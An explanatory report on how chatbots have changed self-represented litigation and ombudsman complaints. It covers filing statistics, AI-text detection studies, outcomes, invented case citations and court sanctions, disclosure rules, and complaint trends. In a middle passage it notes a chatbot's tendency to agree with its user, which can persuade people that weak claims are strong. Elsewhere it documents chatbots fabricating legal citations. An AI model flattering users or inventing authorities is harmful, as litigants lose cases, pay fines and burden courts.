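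That calculation covers people like Ben, but court records suggest that people like Ana account for more of the growth. Cohen-Sasson found that plaintiffs without a lawyer filed about 2,270 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while represented filings fell by about 1,020. Even if all 1,020 of those cases were filed without a lawyer instead, they would account for less than half of the increase. The number of people who switched could be higher if other represented cases replaced theirs.

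Ben's case also shows why results are hard to interpret. By his own estimate, he is better off without a lawyer because he saves the fee, even though he can expect to recover only half as much. If many people made the same choice, the average recovery would fall even if the chatbot did competent work.

### How much AI text the complaints contain

Shah and Levy ran Pangram on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year. It found AI text in 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. Because the sample is small, the last figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

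These complaints came from all filers, including lawyers, but press reports and commentary often get this wrong. MLex presents the figures as evidence about self-represented filings, and the response that Georgetown Law published describes all 1,600 documents as self-represented. The sample contains too few self-represented filings because it comes from a public archive that relies on users of a browser extension to upload court documents, and these users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. If self-represented litigants use chatbots more than lawyers do, the true share across all complaints is higher than 18%.

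AI drafting may be even more common in state courts. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026. They calibrated their detection method for these filings because general-purpose detectors work poorly on legal vocabulary and boilerplate.

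Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints from fiscal 2018 to 2025. All were civil rights cases or fell in a mixed category of suits under other federal statutes, the two areas where self-representation had grown most. Each complaint is ranked from 0 to 1 on three features of style (even sentences, AI-typical words and varied vocabulary) and gets the AI flag if its ranks add up to more than 2.25. For example, a complaint with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 is flagged because they total 2.3.

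Several checks support the measure. The flagging rate rose 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints but only 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose. The share of freely written complaints that scored in the top quarter on all three features rose from 2.1% to 8.3%. Cohen-Sasson also reports a correlation of 0.94 between the flagging rate and ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weaker evidence because any two things that rise steadily for three years will correlate.

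### What happened to the flagged complaints

The main comparison covers freely written complaints that plaintiffs filed after ChatGPT's release and whose cases have ended.

| Result | AI-flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment for one side | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

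The dismissal figures exclude settlements and cases that plaintiffs dropped. The gaps in dismissals and early endings are too large to be due to chance. The difference in win rates is not statistically significant, and was unlikely to be with only three wins among the flagged complaints.

The complaints with more legal citations did worse, which Cohen-Sasson calls a paradox. One explanation is that chatbots make a complaint look more like a legal document without adding the specific facts that the plausibility test requires. This would also explain why AI drafting seems to help with consumer finance complaints, where a company can grant relief without considering whether the complaint would survive in court.

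Another explanation is a selection effect, in which chatbots bring weaker cases to court by making complaints easier to draft. Suppose half of the people with flagged complaints would have sued anyway, and courts dismissed 53.6% of their cases, the same rate as for unflagged complaints. If the other half sued only because drafting had become easy, and courts dismissed 68.6% of their cases, the average would be exactly 61.1%, even though using a chatbot had not hurt anyone's case.

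Consistent with this account, 79.4% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. A few habitual litigants are therefore unlikely to have produced most of the AI text. First-time plaintiffs may bring weaker claims or make more procedural mistakes. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user could also persuade people that a poor claim is a good one. Cohen-Sasson's data cannot separate these explanations.

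Part of the gap may also come from cases that are still pending. Imagine that courts dismiss half of all cases after six months and the other half settle after eighteen. A researcher would find that half of the cases filed three years ago ended in dismissal, but that all of the finished cases filed one year ago did. AI use has grown quickly, so flagged complaints are more recent on average than unflagged ones, and more of the finished ones should be quick dismissals even if AI made no difference. Cohen-Sasson warns that pending cases could distort the results. Comparing complaints filed in the same quarter, and following each for the same length of time, would remove this bias.

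### Stable odds and more settlements

Shah and Levy followed cases for a fixed time but did not separate AI-drafted ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% before ChatGPT to 63% after it, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and losses fell from 19% to 13%. Self-represented litigants won fewer than 1% of these cases in both periods. Cohen-Sasson's win rates are higher only because they exclude every case that ended without a judgment for one side.

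These nearly stable results are compatible with a higher dismissal rate for flagged complaints, which made up 17.5% of the finished cases in the main comparison. If the dismissal rate for those complaints is 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only 1.3 points, which would be hard to notice in quarterly figures. The studies also cover different cases, since Shah and Levy include every case type and Cohen-Sasson includes only two categories.

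The number of cases doubled while the share that settled stayed similar, so many more cases settled. Before ChatGPT, about 390 self-represented cases per quarter settled within 180 days, compared with over 900 in the second quarter of 2025. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. The records do not show what the settlements were worth, and some defendants may have paid a small sum to end a weak case, as companies sometimes do with complaints about fees. Even so, the additional cases settled at least as often as the earlier ones, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots have mostly produced hopeless lawsuits.

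The response published by Georgetown Law cites the fall in losses and the rise in settlements, and argues that courts have less reason to call these cases a burden if results are improving. But dismissals also rose, and a plaintiff whose case a judge dismisses gains no more than one who loses. Together, dismissals and losses fell from about 79% of cases to 76%. That improvement is small, and nobody has shown that AI caused it.

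### Access to drafting and access to a remedy

Cohen-Sasson draws on an older distinction in access-to-justice research between getting into court and getting something from it. Access to drafting is the ability to produce a complaint that a court will accept for filing, while access to a remedy is the ability to get past the judge's early review and obtain a useful result. Chatbots have clearly expanded access to drafting. The settlement figures suggest that more people now get a remedy too, but using AI has not been shown to give a person with a given claim an advantage.

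AI drafting can matter a great deal to people who cannot find a lawyer. MLex reports that Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None would take the case, which alleges discrimination against Asian American applicants. Zhong and his son used AI to write the complaints and later defeated part of a motion to dismiss one of them, which allowed that part of the case to proceed but did not establish that discrimination had occurred.

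Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes how Amr Abouelmagd, a father in an international custody dispute, used ChatGPT along with advice from friends and court clerks. The case reached the Supreme Court, where Justice Sonia Sotomayor ruled in his favour on an emergency motion. His ex-wife had no lawyer either, so the case provides little evidence of how an AI user would fare against one.

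A chatbot can also spoil a claim that a lawyer might have won. James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, told MLex about a plaintiff his firm had opposed, who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he believed AI had drafted. The court struck most of them and then threw out her case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

Cohen-Sasson cites research on procedural justice that treats having one's grievance heard and recorded as a benefit in itself, even for people who lose. That is a fair reason not to count every dismissal as a failure of access. It is less convincing when the case ends before the defendant has answered, as nearly half of the finished flagged cases did.

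### Other possible causes of the rise

In a response published by Georgetown Law, Jason Tashea, who works on technology at the National Center for State Courts, objects that the rise may have economic and political causes. Tashea notes that filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people behind on their debts can rarely afford a lawyer. Tashea also cites a 42% increase in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, although MLex puts the rise at only 13% from 2007 to 2013. Financial hardship could produce the same pattern that Shah and Levy attribute to AI, because the simple case types tend to involve poorer people, while patent and securities cases mostly involve the well-off.

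The court data fit parts of this argument poorly. People who fall behind on debts usually end up in court as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Fee waivers became less common, although a wave of poorer plaintiffs should have made them more common. The climb from 2021 also looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In the second set of court records, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022, and rose above that level only after ChatGPT's release.

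Tashea's political explanation is stronger for 2025. That year the CFPB abandoned or weakened dozens of enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost most of its lawyers. People who might have relied on the government to act had more reason to sue on their own, and civil rights cases were among those that grew fastest. But the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration.

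Shah and Levy write, "We do not claim to identify a causal effect." They argue only that the rise is hard to explain without AI. They have been bolder in interviews. Shah told MLex that the results were "overwhelmingly only really consistent with a general-purpose technology" causing a large shift.

In Cohen-Sasson's data, quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 55% after ChatGPT's release, so roughly 35% of the filings since then are additional. The share of all complaints, both freely written and on forms, that were flagged for AI text rose by 9.8 percentage points. Even if every complaint behind that increase were an additional lawsuit, they would account for less than a third of the growth. But the flag is designed to catch only obvious AI prose, so it misses people who used a chatbot to learn that they had a claim and then wrote the complaint themselves, or who heavily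 edited a chatbot's draft. Chatbots could therefore explain most of the rise, but the text of the complaints does not show it. They probably contributed substantially, with the retreat of federal enforcement adding to the growth in 2025.

### What the volume does to a court

After his divorce, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesotan, filed a federal lawsuit against his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes his case, drawing on *New York Times* reporting. Sauve wrote his first complaint by hand and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction.

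Three months later Sauve sued again with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. He submitted a neatly typed complaint and 50 further filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of supposedly helpful precedents. Someone at the court had to read and catalogue each one and enter it in the public record. Judge Patrick Schiltz then dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling and ordered that any future filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice". Schiltz wrote that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to look for a claim in them.

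AI drafting made the second case much more work for the court, but the case still failed because better writing cannot give a federal court jurisdiction over a dispute that belongs elsewhere. Sauve, who was living in his car, told the *Times* that he planned to keep using AI and would soon produce filings fit for the Supreme Court. Schiltz called the wider trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

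Most cases produce far less paperwork than Sauve's, but the total has grown quickly. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, and the rest of the increase came from more cases. Nearly all the growth per case was in simple case types, where entries rose from 16.4 to 24.3, while complex types stayed at about 19.

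Entries in cases handled by lawyers also rose, by 23%, possibly because law firms use AI too. A one-line notice and a hundred-page motion each count as one entry, so the count is only a rough measure of how much judges and their staff must read.

In The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), Chief Magistrate Judge Scott Varholak predicts that the court's civil caseload will double from its usual 3,500 a year. He partly blames AI-assisted filings, but he also describes about 100 petitions a week from people held in immigration detention, a rate that over a full year would exceed the entire increase. His evidence about AI concerns the work within each case, where self-represented litigants now send longer documents and object to routine rulings that people rarely used to challenge.

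Courts cannot easily add capacity because Congress sets the number of federal judges, and it last increased that number substantially in 1990. Levy told 404 Media in *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* that chatbots may give more people access to the courts but also lengthen the wait. Through 2025, however, self-represented cases took no longer to finish than before.

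Cohen-Sasson opposes banning self-represented litigants from using AI and recommends staff training and better sorting of new cases. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI for some drafting, creating a lower court that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI, or sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the district judges. In Colorado, district judges already routinely refer self-represented litigants' motions to magistrate judges. Varholak's docket has grown from 252 cases in 2016 to 534. The district judges are occupied with detention petitions, and Varholak said "we're all equally crushed".

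## Invented citations and the rules courts have made

AI has given judges more to read, and some of it cites law that does not exist. Since 2023, courts around the world have found or suspected invented citations and similar AI errors in more than 2,300 cases, most of them involving people without a lawyer. A few of these litigants had to pay thousands of dollars or lost an appeal, while others got only a warning.

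### How a fabricated citation arises

In a Missouri appeal, a man without a lawyer relied on a ruling that does not exist, *Smith v. ABC Corporation*, 321 S.W.3d 123 (Mo. App. 2010). The citation gives a volume and page in a series of law reports, followed by the court, the Missouri Court of Appeals, and the year. A language model predicts likely text, and citations are so regular in form that it can produce a convincing one for a case that never happened. It usually cites famous cases correctly because their names and numbers recur in its training data. It is more likely to invent a citation when a user wants an obscure ruling that fits her exact circumstances.

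In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson distinguish five kinds of error that courts have come across. They built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal text containing such errors and asked GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, to find them.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database of cases | 100% |
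| The reference leads to a different case | A database of cases | 97.1% |
| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the ruling | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | The text of the ruling | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers | 18.2% |

These figures do not count false alarms. GPT-5 did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones.

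Liu and colleagues also gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of free ChatGPT and checked the roughly 8,000 citations they produced. The newest version tested, GPT-5.1, got 6.57% wrong, which was worse than some earlier versions. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a three in four chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower that chance. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so current models may do better.

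The judge or the other side usually discovers an invented citation by trying to look up the case. *I've Seen Fake Cites on Both Sides Now* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes *Evans v. Robertson*, a Michigan dispute in which neither party had a lawyer. A magistrate judge checked the docket number of a supposed Nevada ruling and found that it belonged to another case, in which nobody had filed anything on the date given for the ruling.

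A claimant can check citations herself at no cost. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes Citation Lookup, a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that shows which case a citation leads to. She still has to read the case to learn whether it supports her argument, and she may need a paid service to learn whether a later court overturned it.

### What it does to a sound claim

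An invented case supports a point of law, so removing it doesn't change the facts of the claim. If the bank customer from earlier can prove that the bank never investigated her report, she can still prove it after citing a fake precedent. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks such cases, says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that an offending lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", but some still win because they were right on the merits.

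The indirect damage can be worse. A judge who finds one false reference has reason to doubt the others, and may strike the whole document. In July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan struck four filings by self-represented litigants after repeated warnings, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Strikes 4 Filings After Repeated Errors, 'Factitious Citations'* (2026). Some of the citations supported the opposite of what the litigants claimed. If the judge strikes the customer's answer to the bank's motion to dismiss, the judge may decide the motion without her side. The bank can also ask the court to make her pay for what it spent looking for cases that don't exist.

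### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, and if the court discussed AI use more than in passing. It also includes some decisions where a party's AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The court need not have punished anyone, and many entries record only a warning.

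The database grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In a copy downloaded on 12 October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) found that self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%. Several writers had reported a similar share, three in five, in mid-2026, when the database held a little over 1,400 cases.

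The British pattern is similar. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of them as involving litigants in person, the British term for people without a lawyer. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%. Lee includes disputed cases and warns that an entry does not prove anyone used AI.

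Neither list can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-drafted documents people have filed. A thousand bad filings would be 5% of 20,000 but 0.1% of a million. The number of bad filings is also uncertain, because many cases settle before anyone checks the citations, and a judge who notices a false one may ignore it. When the database had 206 entries, Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

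Self-represented litigants seem overrepresented at 59%, since they took part in only 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025. However, the database also covers state courts and appeals, where more people go without a lawyer. Self-represented litigants may also use AI more often, rely on weaker free models, or have nobody to check their work, so the 59% figure does not show that they are more careless than lawyers.

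The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. But the counts for the latest quarters are incomplete, because he finds some decisions late. Without the fourth-quarter cases, the November total is 2,217, but the database listed only 2,184 decisions on 10 October, so at least 33 older decisions have been added since then. More late additions could shrink the gap between the second and third quarters, which is only 59 cases.

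Errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February ruling in which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A judge can find an invented case with a quick search, but has to read a real one to find that it has been misquoted or misstated. A fall in detected errors could therefore overstate the improvement. Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

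### Missouri: an appeal dismissed and $10,000 to pay

Jonathan Karlen, who cited *Smith v. ABC Corporation*, was an employer. A former employee, Molly Kruse, had won a judgment of more than $311,000 for unpaid wages, interest and legal fees, according to News From The States. Kruse, who was seeking redress, therefore had to deal with the invented law.

In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), the Missouri Court of Appeals found that 22 of the 24 case citations in Karlen's brief were false. Karlen apologised and said he had hired an online "consultant" for less than 1% of what a lawyer would charge, without knowing that the consultant would use AI. The judges replied that he had submitted the brief in his own name and certified it. They held him to the same standards as a lawyer and noted that people without lawyers had won appeals there using freely available case law.

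The court dismissed the appeal and ordered Karlen to pay $10,000 towards Kruse's legal costs. The citations were one reason. Karlen had also not signed his brief or supplied a required appendix, even after the court ordered him to, and his statement of facts did not refer to the record. The judges also thought the appeal would have failed even with a proper brief, because he had not adequately answered Kruse's evidence in the lower court.

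The Missouri Court of Appeals awarded $10,000 again in June 2026, in *Boatner v. Hickerson*. Terrina Boatner, who was claiming ownership of a house, had filed a defective first brief. The court referred her to its guide for appellants and gave her a month to correct the brief. Her second brief relied mostly on fictitious cases, and she never supplied a transcript of the hearing her appeal concerned. Here too, the judges had several grounds for dismissal.

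### Michigan: $100 for each false citation

Paul Kimmel, a defendant in a federal case in the Western District of Michigan, argued, among other things, that the state's whistleblower law protected him from being fired. In August 2025 Chief Judge Hala Jarbou found numerous false citations in one of his filings and warned him that more could lead to a penalty. By November he had submitted another 29 false citations.

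In *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, Kimmel blamed his errors on editing mistakes and inaccurate secondary sources. He said he had put quotation marks around one passage for emphasis. Judge Jarbou rejected these explanations, partly because they did not account for most of the errors. Kimmel had repeatedly cited one case for a principle that it essentially contradicted, and his letter of explanation also misrepresented a case.

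Jarbou fined Kimmel $2,900, or $100 for each false citation, and said she would double the rate if he did it again. She relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. What counts as reasonable can depend on who is signing, but people without lawyers are not exempt. She did not decide whether Kimmel had used AI, because the rule covers false citations from any source. She wrote that inventing the citations himself would be more serious than carelessly filing a chatbot's work.

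### The Seventh Circuit: a warning and no penalty

Solomon Jones sued local authorities in Kankakee, Illinois, over a series of arrests. A federal court paused his case while a related criminal case was pending, and he appealed. His reply brief attributed quotations to two real cases that did not contain them.

In *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department* (Scudder, 2026), Jones denied using AI. The judges did not believe him, because his brief was unusually well formatted for someone without a lawyer and attributed its false quotations to relevant cases. They still imposed no penalty, because they had no reason to think he had misled them on purpose or had the training or resources to check citations. The court had also never before given people without lawyers guidance on AI.

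Scudder added that about 60% of the court's recent cases involve at least one self-represented party, and that the judges normally overlook innocent errors. They might have reacted quite differently to a lawyer. But he warned that self-represented litigants must read what they file, and that the court will not accept misstatements they know or should know about.

The judges let Jones's lawsuit continue despite the false quotations. A state court had acquitted him while the appeal was pending, so the judges cancelled the order pausing his lawsuit and sent the case back to the lower court.

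### Why the results differ

The earlier warning to Kimmel largely explains why he had to pay and Jones did not. Kimmel also had 29 false citations, compared with two in Jones's brief. The Missouri court's $10,000 was meant to compensate the opponent, whereas Kimmel's fine went to the court. Rule 11 limits such a fine to what will deter a repeat.

The judges also disagree about how much someone without a lawyer can reasonably check. The Missouri court's view is fair when a cited case does not exist, because a free search will usually reveal that. The Seventh Circuit's view is more persuasive for subtler errors, which take legal reading to detect. Liu and colleagues want courts to provide free access to all rulings. They point to CanLII, Canada's free national database, which makes it reasonable to expect anyone to check that a case exists.

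Large penalties remain unusual. By March 2026, the Charlotin database had several hundred entries for self-represented Americans, at least 24 of whom had paid or owed money for misusing AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. In Oklahoma, a school district asked for $7,000 after its employee Oscar Brownfield cited fictitious cases, but a magistrate judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

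Even a small fine can be a lot for someone who could not afford the filing fee. In *Jarrus v. Governor*, a federal judge in Michigan ordered the plaintiffs to say what they spent on AI. One paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT, which the judge treated as evidence that he could afford some penalty, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025). The subscription is weak evidence of wealth, since $20 a month may be all that someone can spend on legal help.

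### The rules courts have made

Some judges require litigants to disclose AI use. Goren's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* (2026) reports that Marc Treadwell, a federal judge in Georgia, has ordered self-represented plaintiffs to disclose any use of AI and vouch for the accuracy of their filings. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench adopted such a rule early, in a June 2023 practice direction requiring court papers prepared with AI to indicate how the party used it. Despite the rule, CBC's *AI 'gone awry' made up case law, a Manitoba court says* (2026) reports another instance of invented case law there three years later.

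Certification rules require litigants to promise that their filings are accurate, whatever tools they used. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new rule in one American state that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it. In federal courts, a signature already carries a similar promise under Rule 11, so a separate certificate is mainly a reminder, though it could help someone who has never heard of Rule 11.

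A few judges ban AI altogether. One in the Northern District of Ohio forbids it in every case he hears, according to O'Neal's *Pro Se Filings On the Rise with AI, LLM Support*. A ban is hard to enforce, and it denies people without lawyers a tool that could help them understand the other side's papers, even if they never cite a case.

Length limits long predate chatbots, but they restrain AI drafting without requiring anyone to detect it. They save readers time, though they don't prevent a short brief from citing a case that doesn't exist. In *Obi v. Cook County*, a federal judge in Illinois struck a self-represented woman's motion for breaking a local rule on briefs. The motion ran to 10.5 single-spaced pages, equivalent to 21 double-spaced, and one paragraph lasted six pages. The judge separately fined her $5,000 for false citations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for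 "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026).

Other courts rely on guidance. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance says that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have. A judge who suspects that someone without a lawyer has used one may ask what checks they made and remind them that they are responsible for what they submit. Under guidelines from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, any citation to a nonexistent authority may break the rules, but the remedy depends partly on whether the error was isolated or repeated.

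Guidance only works if people see it before they file. Nicole Silverberg, a Las Vegas tenant, sued her former landlord with help from ChatGPT and Grok and cited cases that did not exist, Goren reports. Silverberg told Reuters, "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first." Liu and colleagues found that court guides for self-represented litigants did not mention this risk. They recommend that the guides explain it, set out the possible penalties and link to free tools for checking.

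### Should litigants have to disclose AI use?

Soliman (2026), in *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*, proposes that self-represented litigants attach a statement to each pleading saying whether AI generated any of it. The case for disclosure is that it shows a busy judge which citations to check first and may prompt litigants to check their own. Soliman concedes that courts would struggle to tell whether the statements were true.

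That weakness matters because the people who disclose are probably not the ones who make the most mistakes. Suppose 40 litigants use AI and 8 of them file false citations. If the 20 most careful users disclose, and only 2 of the 8 are among them, a judge who checks only the disclosed filings will give the honest users extra scrutiny and miss three quarters of the filings with false citations.

Some litigants could not correctly say whether AI was used, even if they wanted to. Karlen said he did not know his consultant had used it. Others may not realise that a search engine's summary or a word processor's suggestion counts as using AI.

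Honest users may also fear that a judge will take their arguments less seriously, as the admissions officers did with essays they suspected. Some judges are already wary of self-represented litigants in general. Lee quotes a British ruling that urges "extreme caution" with precedents they cite. Good writing can also arouse suspicion, as it did with Jones. In *Andre v. Warden*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found a self-represented man's filings unusually polished and suspected that a lawyer, rather than a chatbot, had helped him. It ordered him to state under penalty of perjury who had drafted his motion.

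Most of the available evidence on how judges treat disclosure concerns people who admitted using AI after someone had found an error. Vaquill describes two federal appeals in 2026 in which the judges indicated that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties had they been more candid. The pattern is less clear among self-represented litigants. Karlen admitted the problem and apologised, but still had to pay $10,000. Jones denied using AI, was not believed, and paid nothing. These cases differ in too many other ways to show what effect candour had.

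They also provide little information about people who disclose AI use at the start and whose citations are all correct. In a 2024 notice, Canada's Federal Court tried to reassure such people that declaring AI-generated content would not in itself count against them. A researcher could test whether judges keep that promise by giving them identical filings with and without a declaration, but no such experiment on judges appears to have been published.

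On present evidence, a certificate of accuracy is the better rule. It applies to everyone, including people who copy a false citation from a website, and it covers what the court needs to know, which is whether the citations are accurate. Courts could also check citations themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest automated screening at or just before filing, so that a clerk could ask the litigant to correct a citation before the other side spends money on it. In their test, GPT-5 found every nonexistent case. A court that checked all filings this way would not need to know who had used AI.

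## Complaints to ombudsmen

People who complain to an ombudsman do not have to cite any law, so they can avoid the trouble that invented precedents cause in court by citing none. Ombudsmen in several countries say that people cite precedents anyway, sometimes in complaints hundreds of pages long. Several British and European ombudsmen now receive at least a quarter more complaints than they did a year earlier. None appears to have published data on whether AI-drafted complaints succeed more or less often than others.

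### What an ombudsman needs from a claimant

Ireland's public services ombudsman works in a typical way. According to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the service is free, and many cases end informally once staff have raised the problem with the public body. In 2025, staff sent 1,255 people back to the public body because they had not yet given it a chance to answer their complaint.

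The Queensland Ombudsman's *Using AI tools for complaints* asks people for a simple description of the action or decision, the name of the agency responsible, and their direct interest in the matter. It says they do not need a long letter, legislation or case law.

The bank customer with the unauthorised payment could therefore write half a page to the Financial Ombudsman Service, saying when she reported the payment, when the bank refused to refund it, and what she wants. The investigator can get the bank's records and already knows the rules, so a page of statutes would add nothing new. If some of the statutes were wrong or irrelevant, someone would have to spend time finding that out.

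Ombudsmen are a good place to study what AI drafting contributes, because complainants pay no fees and need no legal argument. They still have to learn that the ombudsman exists, put their complaint into words and persist after a first refusal, and a chatbot helps with all three. Its formal prose seems less likely to improve a sound complaint's chances, because the investigator can ask for whatever a clumsy letter left out.

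### How far complaints have risen

The Housing Ombudsman, which deals with complaints about social landlords in England, made 5,000 determinations in 2022–23, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's briefing *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025). The Housing Ombudsman made 7,082 in 2024–25 (its *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*) and 8,783 in 2025–26 (Preddy, 2026, *Housing Ombudsman's Annual Complaints Review finds landlords resolving more issues*). A determination is a decision that follows an investigation, so these figures measure finished cases, not the number of people who complained. They can rise because the office has hired investigators or cleared a backlog, and they can lag behind demand if it is short of staff.

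The number of complaints received is a better measure of demand. The figures below come from the ombudsmen, some as reported by Cambrian News, Solicitor News (*Legal Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints*) and City AM (*Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*).

| Ombudsman | Period | Complaints | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 2025 | 3,490 | +54% |
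| Legal Ombudsman (England and Wales) | 2025–26 | over 14,000 | +37% |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (England) | 2025–26 | 27,625 | +33% |
| Public Services Ombudsman for Wales | 2025–26 | 4,507 | +27% |
| Office of the Ombudsman (Ireland) | 2025 | 5,297 | +11% |
| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | October–December 2025 | 47,300 | −31% |

*Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that the Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with British estate and letting agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. That is growth of about 22% a year.

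Martin Rosenbaum, a journalist who specialises in freedom of information, used information requests to get three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies. In *Generative complaints*, he finds a broad rise among many ups and downs. One of the sharpest swings, at the Pensions Ombudsman in mid-2023, happened because its online form was temporarily unavailable and people rushed to complain when it returned. Monthly counts can therefore change a lot when submitting a complaint becomes harder or easier, even if people have no more to complain about.

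### Separating AI from other causes

Much of the rise in housing complaints has causes that predate chatbots. *Housing ombudsman raises alarm over 474% surge in repair complaints* (Eichler, 2025) reports a 474% increase in complaints about poor living conditions between 2019–20 and 2024–25, a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Housing Ombudsman attributed an earlier surge to bad conditions, new legislation, media attention and the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died after prolonged exposure to mould in a social landlord's flat. The inquest ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, so a simple comparison of housing complaints before and after that date would not separate the inquest's effect from ChatGPT's.

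The Property Ombudsman names the Renters' Rights Act, greater awareness of rights and AI together as causes, without saying how much each contributed.

Housing law cannot explain why people complain more about solicitors or EU institutions. When complaints to unrelated bodies grow rapidly in the same year, the increases probably share at least one cause. AI is a natural candidate, partly because growth at the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman accelerated from 16% to 33% as more people took up chatbots. But declining services and falling trust could also affect many bodies at once. In *What are people complaining about?* (2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributes the rise to a growing gap between what residents expect and what councils provide, and does not mention AI. Complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65%, while those about adult care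 rose by 23%. A chatbot can write about either subject, so conditions in particular services must account for some of the growth.

Greater awareness is the other common explanation. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales says a record 52% of the Welsh public have now heard of the office. But AI can also raise awareness, because chatbots tell people that ombudsmen exist. When Rosenbaum tried some popular ones, they explained how to complain, named the organisation to approach and offered to write a draft. The European Ombudsman believes part of its own increase came from AI tools suggesting the office to people who wanted help with the EU administration.

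Some of these referrals appear to be wrong. The European Ombudsman can examine only EU bodies, and most of the complaints it received in 2025 fell outside its remit, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. Complaints within its remit still rose by 42%, but inquiries rose by only 19%. The office has taken steps to reduce complaints outside its remit.

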